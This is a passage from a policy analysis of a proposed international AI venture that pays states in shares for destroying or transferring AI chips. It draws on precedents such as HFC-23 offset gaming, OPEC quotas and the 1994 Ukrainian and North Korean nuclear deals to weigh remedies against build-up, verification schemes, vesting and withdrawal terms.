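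Regulators tried to prevent abuse by limiting each plant's credits with a baseline from the years up to 2004. The baseline used the plant's HCFC-22 output and its waste ratio, the amount of HFC-23 it made for each tonne of HCFC-22. But regulators announced the programme in 2003. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, point out that this gave plant managers a year or more to raise their own baselines. They cite evidence from Wara (2008), in *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, that plants did raise their output or their waste ratios during the baseline years.

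Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010) examines 19 projects and about 160 of their monitoring reports. The rules credited waste only up to a cut-off ratio of 3% or the plant's own lowest ratio in the baseline years, whichever was lower. In 11 of the projects, the plants later ran at or just above their cut-off, although their ratios had generally varied much more before. One plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its annual limit for credits, then cut production or shut down until the first day of the next crediting year.

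Two plants reached their limits early and then could earn no credits for a whole monitoring period. Both produced much less waste per tonne of refrigerant in that period, and one cut its ratio to 1.1%. This is close to an experiment, because the reward changed while the plants stayed the same. Lambert Schneider's *Perverse incentives under the CDM* reports the same pattern. But the evidence comes from only two plants, and a few others seem never to have taken advantage of the rules.

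Carbon Market Watch took its figures from the plants' own reports. The CDM's board suspended the crediting method in 2010 after a UN panel confirmed major loopholes, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011).

Schneider and Anja Kollmuss later found more extreme behaviour in Russia, under a related Kyoto scheme with weaker international oversight. At one plant, waste of another greenhouse gas, SF₆, rose from 2% of useful production before the plant could earn credits to 16.9% afterwards. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that useful output did not rise to match, and that Schneider estimated the excess at 28 to 33 million credits. According to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, three large projects removed safeguards from their documents in 2011 and then increased gas production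 to unprecedented levels.

Kollmuss told The Daily Star, in *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, that researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a plant to make eight times as much waste per tonne of product as soon as someone pays to have the waste destroyed. The Russian plants and the two CDM plants that cut their waste when credits stopped are strong evidence of deliberate build-up.

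Even so, the CDM may not have overpaid these plants in total. Munnings and colleagues compared credits with likely emissions at 12 projects in China and Mexico from 2006 to 2013. The baselines stayed fixed while the industry grew, so in later years plants destroyed a lot of gas without receiving credit for it. This nearly cancelled out the excess credits. The estimate depends on how fast emissions would have grown without the CDM, which nobody could observe. The result suggests that an old baseline for AI can offset some manipulation when capability is growing quickly, although the states that manipulate most may not be the ones that lose from it.

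The CDM also excluded new plants by requiring at least three years of operation in the baseline period, so nobody could build a factory just to collect credits. State D might similarly build a data centre just to gain shares in the venture.

### Quotas for refrigerants and oil

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 covers HFCs made on purpose, mainly for cooling. It set the baseline for China and many other developing countries at their average HFC production and consumption from 2020 to 2022, and froze both from 2024. Chinese producers therefore knew years in advance which years would count. They expanded production and sold at very low prices during the baseline years, in what the industry openly described as a fight for quotas. Prices rose steeply once the quotas took effect.

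Selling at a loss to win a quota is probably deliberate build-up. But weak demand during the pandemic and too many new factories would also have pushed prices down, so the extra output may not all have been meant to win quotas. These gases were also useful products, unlike the waste from the CDM plants.

Oil exporters have had a similar incentive to exaggerate. In the 1980s, OPEC members argued over how much each could produce, and large reserves strengthened a country's case. Kuwait raised its declared reserves from about 67 billion barrels to about 93 billion in the mid-1980s. The United Arab Emirates roughly tripled its figure in 1986, and Saudi Arabia increased its own by about half soon afterwards. None announced discoveries large enough to explain the increases.

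These revisions fit the incentive but do not prove that states acted on it. Western companies had produced many of the earlier estimates and may have been too cautious. The increases were also only on paper, so they cost almost nothing and required no drilling. Crediting only the chips that states hand over would prevent such exaggeration too.

Quotas based on production capacity are harder to inflate on paper, but a state can still raise its quota by building real capacity. In 2021 the United Arab Emirates held up an agreement among OPEC and its allies until they raised its baseline from about 3.2 million barrels a day to 3.5 million. It had spent heavily on new capacity and did not want to leave it idle. In November 2025 the group agreed to have members' maximum sustainable capacity assessed in 2026 and to use the results to set quotas for 2027. A member that expects such an assessment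 has a reason to drill more wells. But it could also sell the extra oil if the quotas collapsed, so its investment is again consistent with building up for a quota but does not prove that motive.

### Nuclear programmes as bargaining chips

States have also bargained with nuclear latency, the ability to build a nuclear weapon without having built one. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) compares how Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran used it to seek concessions from more powerful states. Volpe argues that a state needs enough capability to make its threat to build a bomb believable, but if it gets too close to having one, others stop believing its promise to hold back. In his account, a state's bargaining position is strongest around the point where it can make the material for a bomb.

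North Korea won large concessions for a small nuclear programme. In 1994 it froze its plutonium facilities in return for a promise of two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. Iran expanded from about 160 uranium-enrichment centrifuges in 2003 to about 19,000 a decade later, then agreed to remove roughly two-thirds of them in exchange for sanctions relief.

Neither case shows that a state built its programme to sell it. Both governments had military reasons to want the capability, and Japan and West Germany had large civilian nuclear industries. Timing can suggest that a state expanded a programme during talks to improve its terms, but its leaders may also have been preparing for the talks to fail.

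In Volpe's cases, a state that went too far found it harder to get a deal. A renunciation key would remove that upper limit, because each additional chip would add to a state's share however many it already had, as long as inspectors could confirm that the chips were gone.

### If the deal fails after a build-up

States would buy the extra chips before anyone knew whether the agreement would hold. If the talks failed, the world would have more AI capability than if nobody had proposed allocating shares this way.

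Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a similar danger in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where the US and China agree to pause advances in AI software but keep adding chips. The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI too quickly for people to intervene. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would speed this up about fivefold. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start would take about two weeks if the deal failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

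By the same estimate, doubling the world's stock before signing would make the process about 1.6 times as fast, so a year would become a little over seven months. That effect is much smaller, and the estimate is very uncertain, but the speed-up would still be a real disadvantage for the members.

Forethought also counts how many separate projects could set off such an explosion. Build-up for surrender could raise this number proportionally more than it raises the world's stock of chips, because the key encourages states that had no programme to start one. If D bought 6.6 million chips, the world's stock would rise by about a quarter, but the number of states with more than a million chips would rise from two to three.

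How much such a buildup matters depends on what one expects to happen without it. Forethought notes that someone who thinks an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone has little reason to fear a faster one. There is more reason to worry if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented the explosion. More chips also have a safety benefit, because they let developers use less efficient AI systems whose reasoning is easier to read.

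Once the treaty is in force, the danger remains only if surrendered chips are frozen instead of destroyed. The AI Futures Project proposes putting each power's data centres within easy reach of the other, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that either side can destroy them if the other cheats. Forethought doubts that a government would destroy the other's data centres, since it would lose its own in return and might prefer to race. It leans towards limiting chips first, because members could add more later but would find it very hard to give up valuable ones. This is a reason to stop chip purchases as soon as serious talks on the venture begin, even if the shares take years to settle.

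### Remedies tested on the four states

The table compares several remedies, using the same stocks and a $500 billion pool. In one case, B goes from 4 million chips to 8 million for $100 billion. In the other, D buys its first million chips for $25 billion. The last two columns show how much each purchase adds to the value of the buyer's share.

| Rule | B's share before and after doubling | B's gain | D's gain |
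|---|---|---|---|
| Plain proportional key | 16% → 27.6% | $58 billion | $19 billion |
| Cut-off date before the purchases | 16% → 16% | None | None |
| Average over 24 months, purchases three months before the end | 16% → 17.6% | $8 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Credited growth capped at 20% | 16% → 18.6% | $13 billion | None |
| Late purchases count for a quarter | 16% → 19.2% | $16 billion | $5 billion |
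| Pool half as large | 16% → 27.6% | $29 billion | $10 billion |
| Shares by square root of chips | 26.8% → 34.1% | $37 billion | $59 billion |

In theory, a cut-off date works best. But it has to fall before states expect shares to be allocated this way, or they will build up first, as the chemical plants did in 2003 and 2004. The members could choose a date already in the past, though that would ignore any later growth that wasn't meant to win a larger share. States would also need a separate duty to shut down the chips that earn them no share, or they would keep them.

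The members may also find it hard to stick to the cut-off date. If B doubles its chips after that date, it can do better without a deal and may refuse to sign for its old share. Giving it extra from the rest of the venture would get it to join, but a state that expects this will build up anyway. A cut-off therefore stops the key from rewarding a build-up, but a state can still gain bargaining strength by building up.

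Averaging helps against last-minute purchases, but it helps much less if states know when the period begins. If B doubled its stock on the first day, its average would be 8 million and it would get the full 27.6%. The Kigali baseline had this weakness because producers had four years to prepare for it.

A growth cap limits how much any state can gain, but states may treat it as a target. The chemical plants that produced up to their limits and then stopped suggest that this is a serious risk. If A, B and C all grew by 20%, they would buy 5 million chips for $125 billion and their shares would stay at 80%, 16% and 4%. The cap does keep D out completely, because D has no chips to grow from.

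Discounting late purchases is more flexible. If a late chip counts for a quarter, it can add at most $5,000 to a state's share, so buying one just to surrender it is profitable only if the chip keeps more than 80% of its value. The state still earns something for handing over late chips it bought for ordinary reasons. But the members must be able to date each purchase, because states might try to pass off new chips as old ones. Serial numbers and sales records would help, except with smuggled chips.

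A smaller pool reduces every state's incentive in proportion, and below a certain size it removes the incentive altogether. For a state with no chips, buying one pays only if:

value of the pool / total chips surrendered > net cost of one chip

Multiplying both sides by the number of chips surrendered shows that buying chips to surrender is profitable only if the pool is worth more than their combined net cost. In the example, 25 million chips at a net cost of $12,500 each come to about $313 billion, so build-up would be profitable with a $500 billion pool but not with a $250 billion one. States that already have chips gain less from each extra one, so a pool small enough to deter states without chips also deters them.

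This fits with the compensation argument, which would also limit the pool to what states lose. But A's companies may lose future profits far greater than the price of their chips. A pool large enough to compensate them could make it worthwhile for D to buy chips, collect its share and shred all the chips. The members could avoid this by paying for lost profits separately, in proportion to past income from AI, because D has no such income.

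The members could instead divide the pool in proportion to the square root of each state's chip count. B would then gain 7.3 percentage points from doubling its chips, rather than 11.6. In the contest between two equal states, each would spend $50 billion rather than $100 billion.

But the same rule credits a state's first chips very generously. D's first million chips would earn it 11.8% of the pool, worth $59 billion, more than twice what it paid. Square roots therefore reduce the temptation to build up for states like B but greatly increase it for states like D. The members could use them safely only with a cut-off date or some other rule that denies newcomers credit.

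Square roots also reward a bloc for filing as several states. Suppose B is a union of four countries with a million chips each. Its countries would get 42.2% of the pool between them if they filed separately, compared with 26.8% as a single member. The European Union, with 27 countries, would have an even stronger reason to file separately if they all had chips. Similarly, if D were a close ally of A, A could move 5 million chips to D and raise their combined share from 59.9% to 67.1% without either state buying anything. Under a proportional key, splitting up or moving chips between allies doesn't change their combined share, which is a strong reason to keep that key.

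Combining remedies would probably work better than using one alone. The members could give full credit to chips held on a past date, give quarter credit to later ones, and cap the pool at $250 billion. One more late chip would then add at most $2,500 to a state's share, or 10% of the chip's price, compared with $20,000 under the plain key. States would have little reason to buy chips only for the pool, although B could still build up in the hope of a better offer from outside the pool.

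## Verifying the surrender and paying over time

Before signing, a state gains by overstating its capability, because a larger declaration brings a larger share. After signing, it gains by secretly keeping some of what it declared, because hidden chips are most valuable once the other states have given theirs up.

Paying only for chips that reach the inspectors removes the first temptation and weakens the second. In the example with 25 million chips and a $500 billion pool, if State B hides 400,000 of its 4 million chips, its share falls from 16% to 14.6%. It loses $6.8 billion, or about $17,000 for each hidden chip, so it has a reason to hide chips only if each is worth more than that in secret.

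### Whether smuggled chips should count

The same payment rewards a state for revealing smuggled chips. If only the US and China divided the $500 billion pool, and China's smuggled stock matched Epoch AI's median estimate, full credit would be worth about $27,000 to China for each smuggled H100-equivalent, and half credit about $14,000.

A state that gets no shares for giving up a smuggled chip will probably keep it. The members should therefore give at least partial credit for smuggled chips, even though the United States would object to rewarding a breach of its export rules. To qualify, the state should have to declare the chips during a fixed amnesty, and their serial numbers should show that they predate the talks. A state should lose shares if inspectors find smuggled chips after the amnesty.

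Outsiders can partly check such declarations. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchase by universities and research institutes.

### From declaration to inspection

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, set out verification steps in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its draft treaty offers no shares, but a global AI venture could use much of its verification procedure.

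Each state would first declare every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, according to MIRI's *Summary*, is about what a well-funded university laboratory might have. MIRI chose the limit partly because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest training run the draft allows. States would have 120 days to submit a register of locations, chip types, quantities and serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days.

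Inspectors would then compare the register with the chips. They can catch an inflated list by checking a small sample. If 5% of the chips on B's list don't exist, a random sample of 90 will almost certainly include at least one of them:

chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 99%

This works only if B cannot move the same chips between sites ahead of the inspectors, so the inspectors would have to seal each site or visit several on the same day.

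Hidden chips are much harder to find, because there is no list to sample from. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. It is unsure about those with 1,000 and expects clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. B could spread its 400,000 hidden chips over 400 sites of 1,000 each. The draft allows 20 short-notice "challenge inspections" a year in any one country, so at one site per visit, inspectors would need 20 years to see them all. The US and China could agree to raise the limit, but every challenge inspection needs the consent of both, so either could block a visit to its own territory. A venture could pause a state's payments whenever it refuses a visit, without proving that the state cheated.

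The third step is to consolidate the chips in monitored sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters would move their chips into bigger facilities and use them remotely. The website If Anyone Builds It, which carries a version of the draft, describes the option of starting with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and adding those above 10,000 over the next 30. This would suit the inspectors' limited capacity but give states more time to hide smaller clusters. A venture's members could discourage that by giving less credit for chips that arrive late.

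MIRI would let owners keep their chips and run approved work on them. A venture would also need the state to destroy, transfer or lock its chips. Under MIRI's rules, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and nobody may salvage parts without permission. States must also give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors may watch the move. The venture should also test each chip before the state destroys it, so that broken chips earn no share, and should credit a transferred chip only when it arrives.

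Inspection has to continue afterwards, especially for locked chips. MIRI lists cameras, resident inspectors and measurements of power use and network traffic, and proposes that states switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. It points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspection could begin at once, but inspectors would need access to the data centres. Devices on the chips could eventually do some of the checking remotely. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that versions able to withstand a cheating government would take two to five years to develop. IFP recommends that the US government coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that the full set of tools still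 needs a trial.

### Tracing chips under Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, presents its recommendation as a scenario in which the US and China take joint control of the supply of new chips. They also have to find the existing chips before they can move them into data centres open to each other's auditors. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in huge data centres and the records of Nvidia, TSMC and other companies would lead to the rest.

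In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives a similar figure, about 99%, for the share of computing power in large data centres that states could declare. He puts the initial cost of verification hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars and thinks it would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

A worldwide figure of 98.5% could still leave a serious gap in one country. At the end of 2025, the missing 1.5% would have been about 315,000 H100-equivalents. If they were all in China, they would have made up 17% of its stock. Nvidia's records are least useful for smuggled chips, since they list the first buyer, not the final one. Many smuggled chips may be in large data centres that inspectors would find anyway, so the estimate could still be right. *Introducing Plan A* adds that a secret project with 1.5% of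 the world's chips would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

Plan A fits poorly with a renunciation key, because it is meant to let states reverse what they do. Kokotajlo says that if the deal fails, states should destroy the data centres built since signing and return roughly to where they started. Forethought notes that countries would also keep chips in "cold storage" at their pre-deal levels, with 80% in the United States, 8% in China and 12% elsewhere. A state that can take its old chips out of storage has given up very little, so there would be little to compensate under the key.

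*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A describes in detail how each side could watch and destroy the other's chips, but says almost nothing about how they would decide what to allow. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents settle a dispute over a new training method by bargaining and threatening each other. The critique argues that an international agreement should leave less room for such contests, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system was meant to do. One of Plan A's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on the status quo, and that the team would accept a better structure if someone proposed one.

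That reply is reasonable for two powers that keep their chips and can go on bargaining. It doesn't help a state that has shredded its chips and is waiting for its shares, because someone has to decide whether it has met the conditions. If every member must approve the transfer, A can withhold B's shares for no good reason. If only a unanimous vote can stop the transfer, B can cheat and still get its shares as long as one ally votes with it. It might be better for inspectors to certify each stage and for B to receive the shares automatically after 30 days, unless an arbitration panel finds a breach.

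In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that a common danger does not settle who keeps the technological lead or how states divide the gains. He thinks the concessions that make Plan A attractive to China are the ones most likely to make it unacceptable in Washington. Allocating shares by the capability each state gives up would give the United States a large share of the gains in return for its lead, but Washington might still prefer to keep the lead.

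### Paying for rebuild time

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) argues that nations may be much more likely to agree on rules they can reliably verify. By that standard, it is far better to grant shares for giving up chips and factories than for giving up people and models.

| What the state does | What inspectors can confirm | Time to regain the capability |
|---|---|---|
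| Shreds chips | Serial numbers and destruction | Months if it can buy more, years if it cannot |
| Locks chips | Unbroken seals and no power use | Days or weeks |
| Dismantles factories | Removal or destruction of the machines | Several years |
| Stops researchers' work | Where they work and what they say in interviews | Weeks at first |
| Deletes a model | Deletion of the copies they know about | Minutes, if it kept another copy |

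Factories are the easiest to watch because there are so few. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). To monitor researchers, MIRI suggests interviewing them, checking where they work, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. It estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could keep track of so few people, but they could not tell what someone was thinking about at home.

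The members could adjust the credit for each chip by its rebuild time. If they want at least three years' warning before a state can return to the frontier, the rule could be:

credit = chips given up × (rebuild time in years / 3), up to full credit

Suppose the other states receive full credit for their 21 million chips. If B shreds its 4 million and would need three years to replace them, it gets 16% of the pool. If it could buy replacements within a year, it gets 6%. If it only locks the chips and could restart them in a month, it gets about 0.5%.

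This rule gives states a strong reason to shred chips instead of locking them, but it makes B's share depend on decisions in other countries. B's rebuild time is long only if C has closed its factories or refuses to sell to B. Constructing the buildings adds little to that time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* reports that one company completed a frontier data centre in about four months. MIRI thinks that if chips and factories were eliminated everywhere, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed for superintelligence.

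Rebuild times also shrink as AI methods improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, two years after signing, B's 400,000 hidden chips could do what 3.6 million could do at signing. MIRI would therefore restrict research on better training methods. Without such a restriction, a rebuild time measured at signing would soon be an overestimate, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters.

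### Once a state has nothing left to withhold

Rebuild time also determines how much bargaining power a state keeps. If B destroys its chips on the first day, the others can cut its share later and B can do little about it. If B only locks them, it can threaten to break the seals unless the others compensate it again. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because each side would benefit from a promise it may later have good reason to break. Two nuclear agreements of 1994 illustrate both sides of the problem.

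When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, more than in any country except Russia and the United States. Moscow kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine could not readily have fired the warheads. But they contained valuable uranium, and Ukraine wanted payment for it as well as protection from Russia.

The American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed on terms in the Trilateral Statement of January 1994. Over the first ten months, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, and Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States would advance Russia $60 million and give Ukraine at least $175 million to help with dismantling. Russia also agreed privately to cancel Ukrainian energy debts in return for the uranium in the smaller, tactical weapons it had removed by May 1992. This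 part of the deal worked, and the last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996.

In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. The Americans insisted on calling these promises "assurances" because "guarantees" would have implied a duty to defend Ukraine. If questions arose about the commitments, the three powers had promised only to consult, and if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, only to seek help from the UN Security Council.

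Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and stayed away when Ukraine called for the consultations promised in the Budapest Memorandum. In 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and sent weapons, but the memorandum did not oblige them to fight. Around 2000, Ukraine had handed Russia 11 bombers and about 575 cruise missiles to pay off gas debts, and Ukrainian officials say Russia has since fired some of those missiles at Ukraine. A state that sends its chips to a data centre controlled by a rival similarly risks having them used against it.

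Nobody knows whether keeping the warheads would have prevented the invasion. To keep them, Ukraine would have had to build its own launch controls, maintain ageing weapons and accept isolation from the West. Russia delivered the fuel it owed as payment while Ukraine still had warheads to hold back. It broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders long after the last warhead had gone, and the memorandum set no penalty for doing so. The members that pay for a surrender should therefore also put something at risk. For example, if A attacked B or cancelled B's shares, A could forfeit shares of its own.

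North Korea gave up much less. Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, it froze its plutonium program in return for oil and reactors, but kept the plutonium plant at Yongbyon and about 8,000 used fuel rods containing plutonium in the country, under inspection. When the United States asked in 1998 to inspect a suspicious underground site, North Korea demanded $300 million. It admitted inspectors in 1999, after the United States promised more food aid.

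The power reactors were due by about 2003, but builders did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. That October the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments soon stopped. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted Yongbyon. It tested a bomb in 2006.

In 2007 North Korea agreed to disable its Yongbyon nuclear site for up to a million tonnes of fuel oil or equivalent aid. It blew up the reactor's cooling tower in 2008 but resumed plutonium production in 2009. In 2012 it offered to suspend nuclear activity at Yongbyon in a deal that included 240,000 tonnes of food aid, but the agreement collapsed within weeks.

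The first freeze did stop plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, and the United States and its partners were late in delivering what they had promised. But North Korea could sell the same restraint again because it had kept the means to end it. This suggests the members should pay for locked chips by the year, like rent, and give permanent shares only for chips that a state destroys or permanently transfers.

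### Payment terms

Vesting, or releasing shares in stages, copies the successful part of the Ukrainian deal. Each side risks only one stage at a time, but the last stage remains a problem. Once B has given up its final chip, it must trust the others to release any shares they still owe. But if they release all the shares before then, B can keep its last chips.

Escrow reduces the danger that the others will refuse to pay. At signing, the venture issues all of B's shares to a neutral trustee, who releases a portion each time inspectors certify a stage. But the government of the country where the trustee is based can interfere. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. B would therefore want the trustee in a country that A could not easily pressure, while A would want it in one that it could.

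Forfeiture makes it more expensive to hide chips. Suppose B hides 400,000 chips and inspectors have a 10% chance of finding them. If B would lose its whole share when caught, its expected loss is about $7.3 billion, or $18,000 per hidden chip. B already gives up $17,000 per chip by not declaring them, so forfeiture more than doubles its total expected loss. But a harsh penalty also gives the other members a reason to accuse B falsely, because their own shares would become more valuable if B forfeited its share. Forfeited shares could go to a fund for inspections so that no accuser gains.

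B also needs protection against dilution. If the pool is 40% of the venture, B's 16% of the pool is 6.4% of the whole. If the venture then increased its total number of shares by a quarter and gave all the new ones to A, B's stake would fall to 5.1%. The usual protection is a right to buy enough of any new issue to keep the same percentage, but B may not have the money. The treaty could also require the venture to sell new shares at an independently assessed price, which would protect the value of B's stake but not its share of the votes.

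A could reduce the value of B's shares without issuing new ones. If A's companies supplied the venture with electricity and data centres at inflated prices, the profits would go to them before any dividend reached B. States with no financial stake in such contracts should have to approve them.

### A vesting schedule for State B

B is due 16% of the $500 billion pool, or $80 billion, for destroying or transferring 4 million chips. The schedule below assumes that the pool keeps its value and that B earns full credit.

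| Time after signing | What inspectors certify | Part of B's shares released | Value | Chips B still has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | The register is accurate | 5% | $4 billion | 4 million |
| 1 year | B has given up 1.5 million chips | 25% | $20 billion | 2.5 million |
| 2 years | B has given up the other 2.5 million | 35% | $28 billion | None declared |
| 3 to 7 years | No hidden chips or new programme | 7% a year | $5.6 billion a year | None declared |

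A gives up the same fraction of its chips as B at each stage, 7.5 million chips in the first year and 12.5 million in the second, so it always has five times as many as B. If A falls behind, B can wait without losing its place in the schedule. The members fix B's share at 16% based on the checked registers, so it does not change while others are still handing over chips.

After two years, B has no declared chips left and has received $52 billion. The other $28 billion is in escrow. This money protects the others if B has hidden chips, but B could lose it if they treated B unfairly. A longer final period would increase both the deterrent and B's risk.

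The deterrent also weakens with every payment. By the start of the seventh year, only $5.6 billion remains in escrow, and after that year nothing is left to withhold. To keep a deterrent in place, the members could make some of B's released shares permanently subject to forfeiture for serious breaches, such as training a forbidden model. B should accept this only if the arbitrators are independent and A's shares are subject to the same rule.

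### When a state leaves or the agreement ends

A state that could keep all its shares after leaving might collect its payment and then rebuild the capability it gave up. MIRI would require 12 months' notice and make the departing state remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment from its territory or disable them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends four months' notice, to give members time to respond if an outsider starts building a frontier data centre. A venture probably needs the longer period, because inspectors have to confirm that the state is not leaving with hidden chips.

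The treaty should say clearly whether members may leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even a clear clause may not prevent a dispute. For example, the United Nations does not regard North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate, but North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway.

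Under one reasonable rule, a departing state would immediately lose its votes and any unreleased shares. The trustee would hold the dividends on the state's other shares for as long as the state would need to rebuild its frontier capability, and pay them out only if inspectors found no new frontier programme. The state should keep more if it left because another member had broken the treaty. Otherwise, a member could drive another out by mistreating it and then benefit from the shares that state lost.

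If the members jointly end the agreement because they no longer think the limits are necessary, the shares can continue as ownership of a company. A collapse is much harder to handle, because most of the venture's data centres might be in one country, which could seize them and leave B's shares worth little.

Returning the chips would seem fair but could be dangerous. Suppose the four states had transferred all 25 million chips to the venture, with 40% of the ownership in the renunciation pool and the rest divided equally. If the venture then distributed its chips according to ownership, the result would be:

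| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips given up (millions) | 20 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ownership of the venture | 47% | 21.4% | 16.6% | 15% |
| Chips received at the end (millions) | 11.75 | 5.35 | 4.15 | 3.75 |

The number of states with more than 3 million chips would rise from two to four, and D would have a frontier-scale stock for the first time. A would have over 8 million fewer chips than at signing, so it would have good reason to seize the data centres before the distribution. Destroying the chips and dividing only the venture's money and other property would be safer. The members would need to keep some of that money outside the host country from the start and give several members the means to shut down the data centres.
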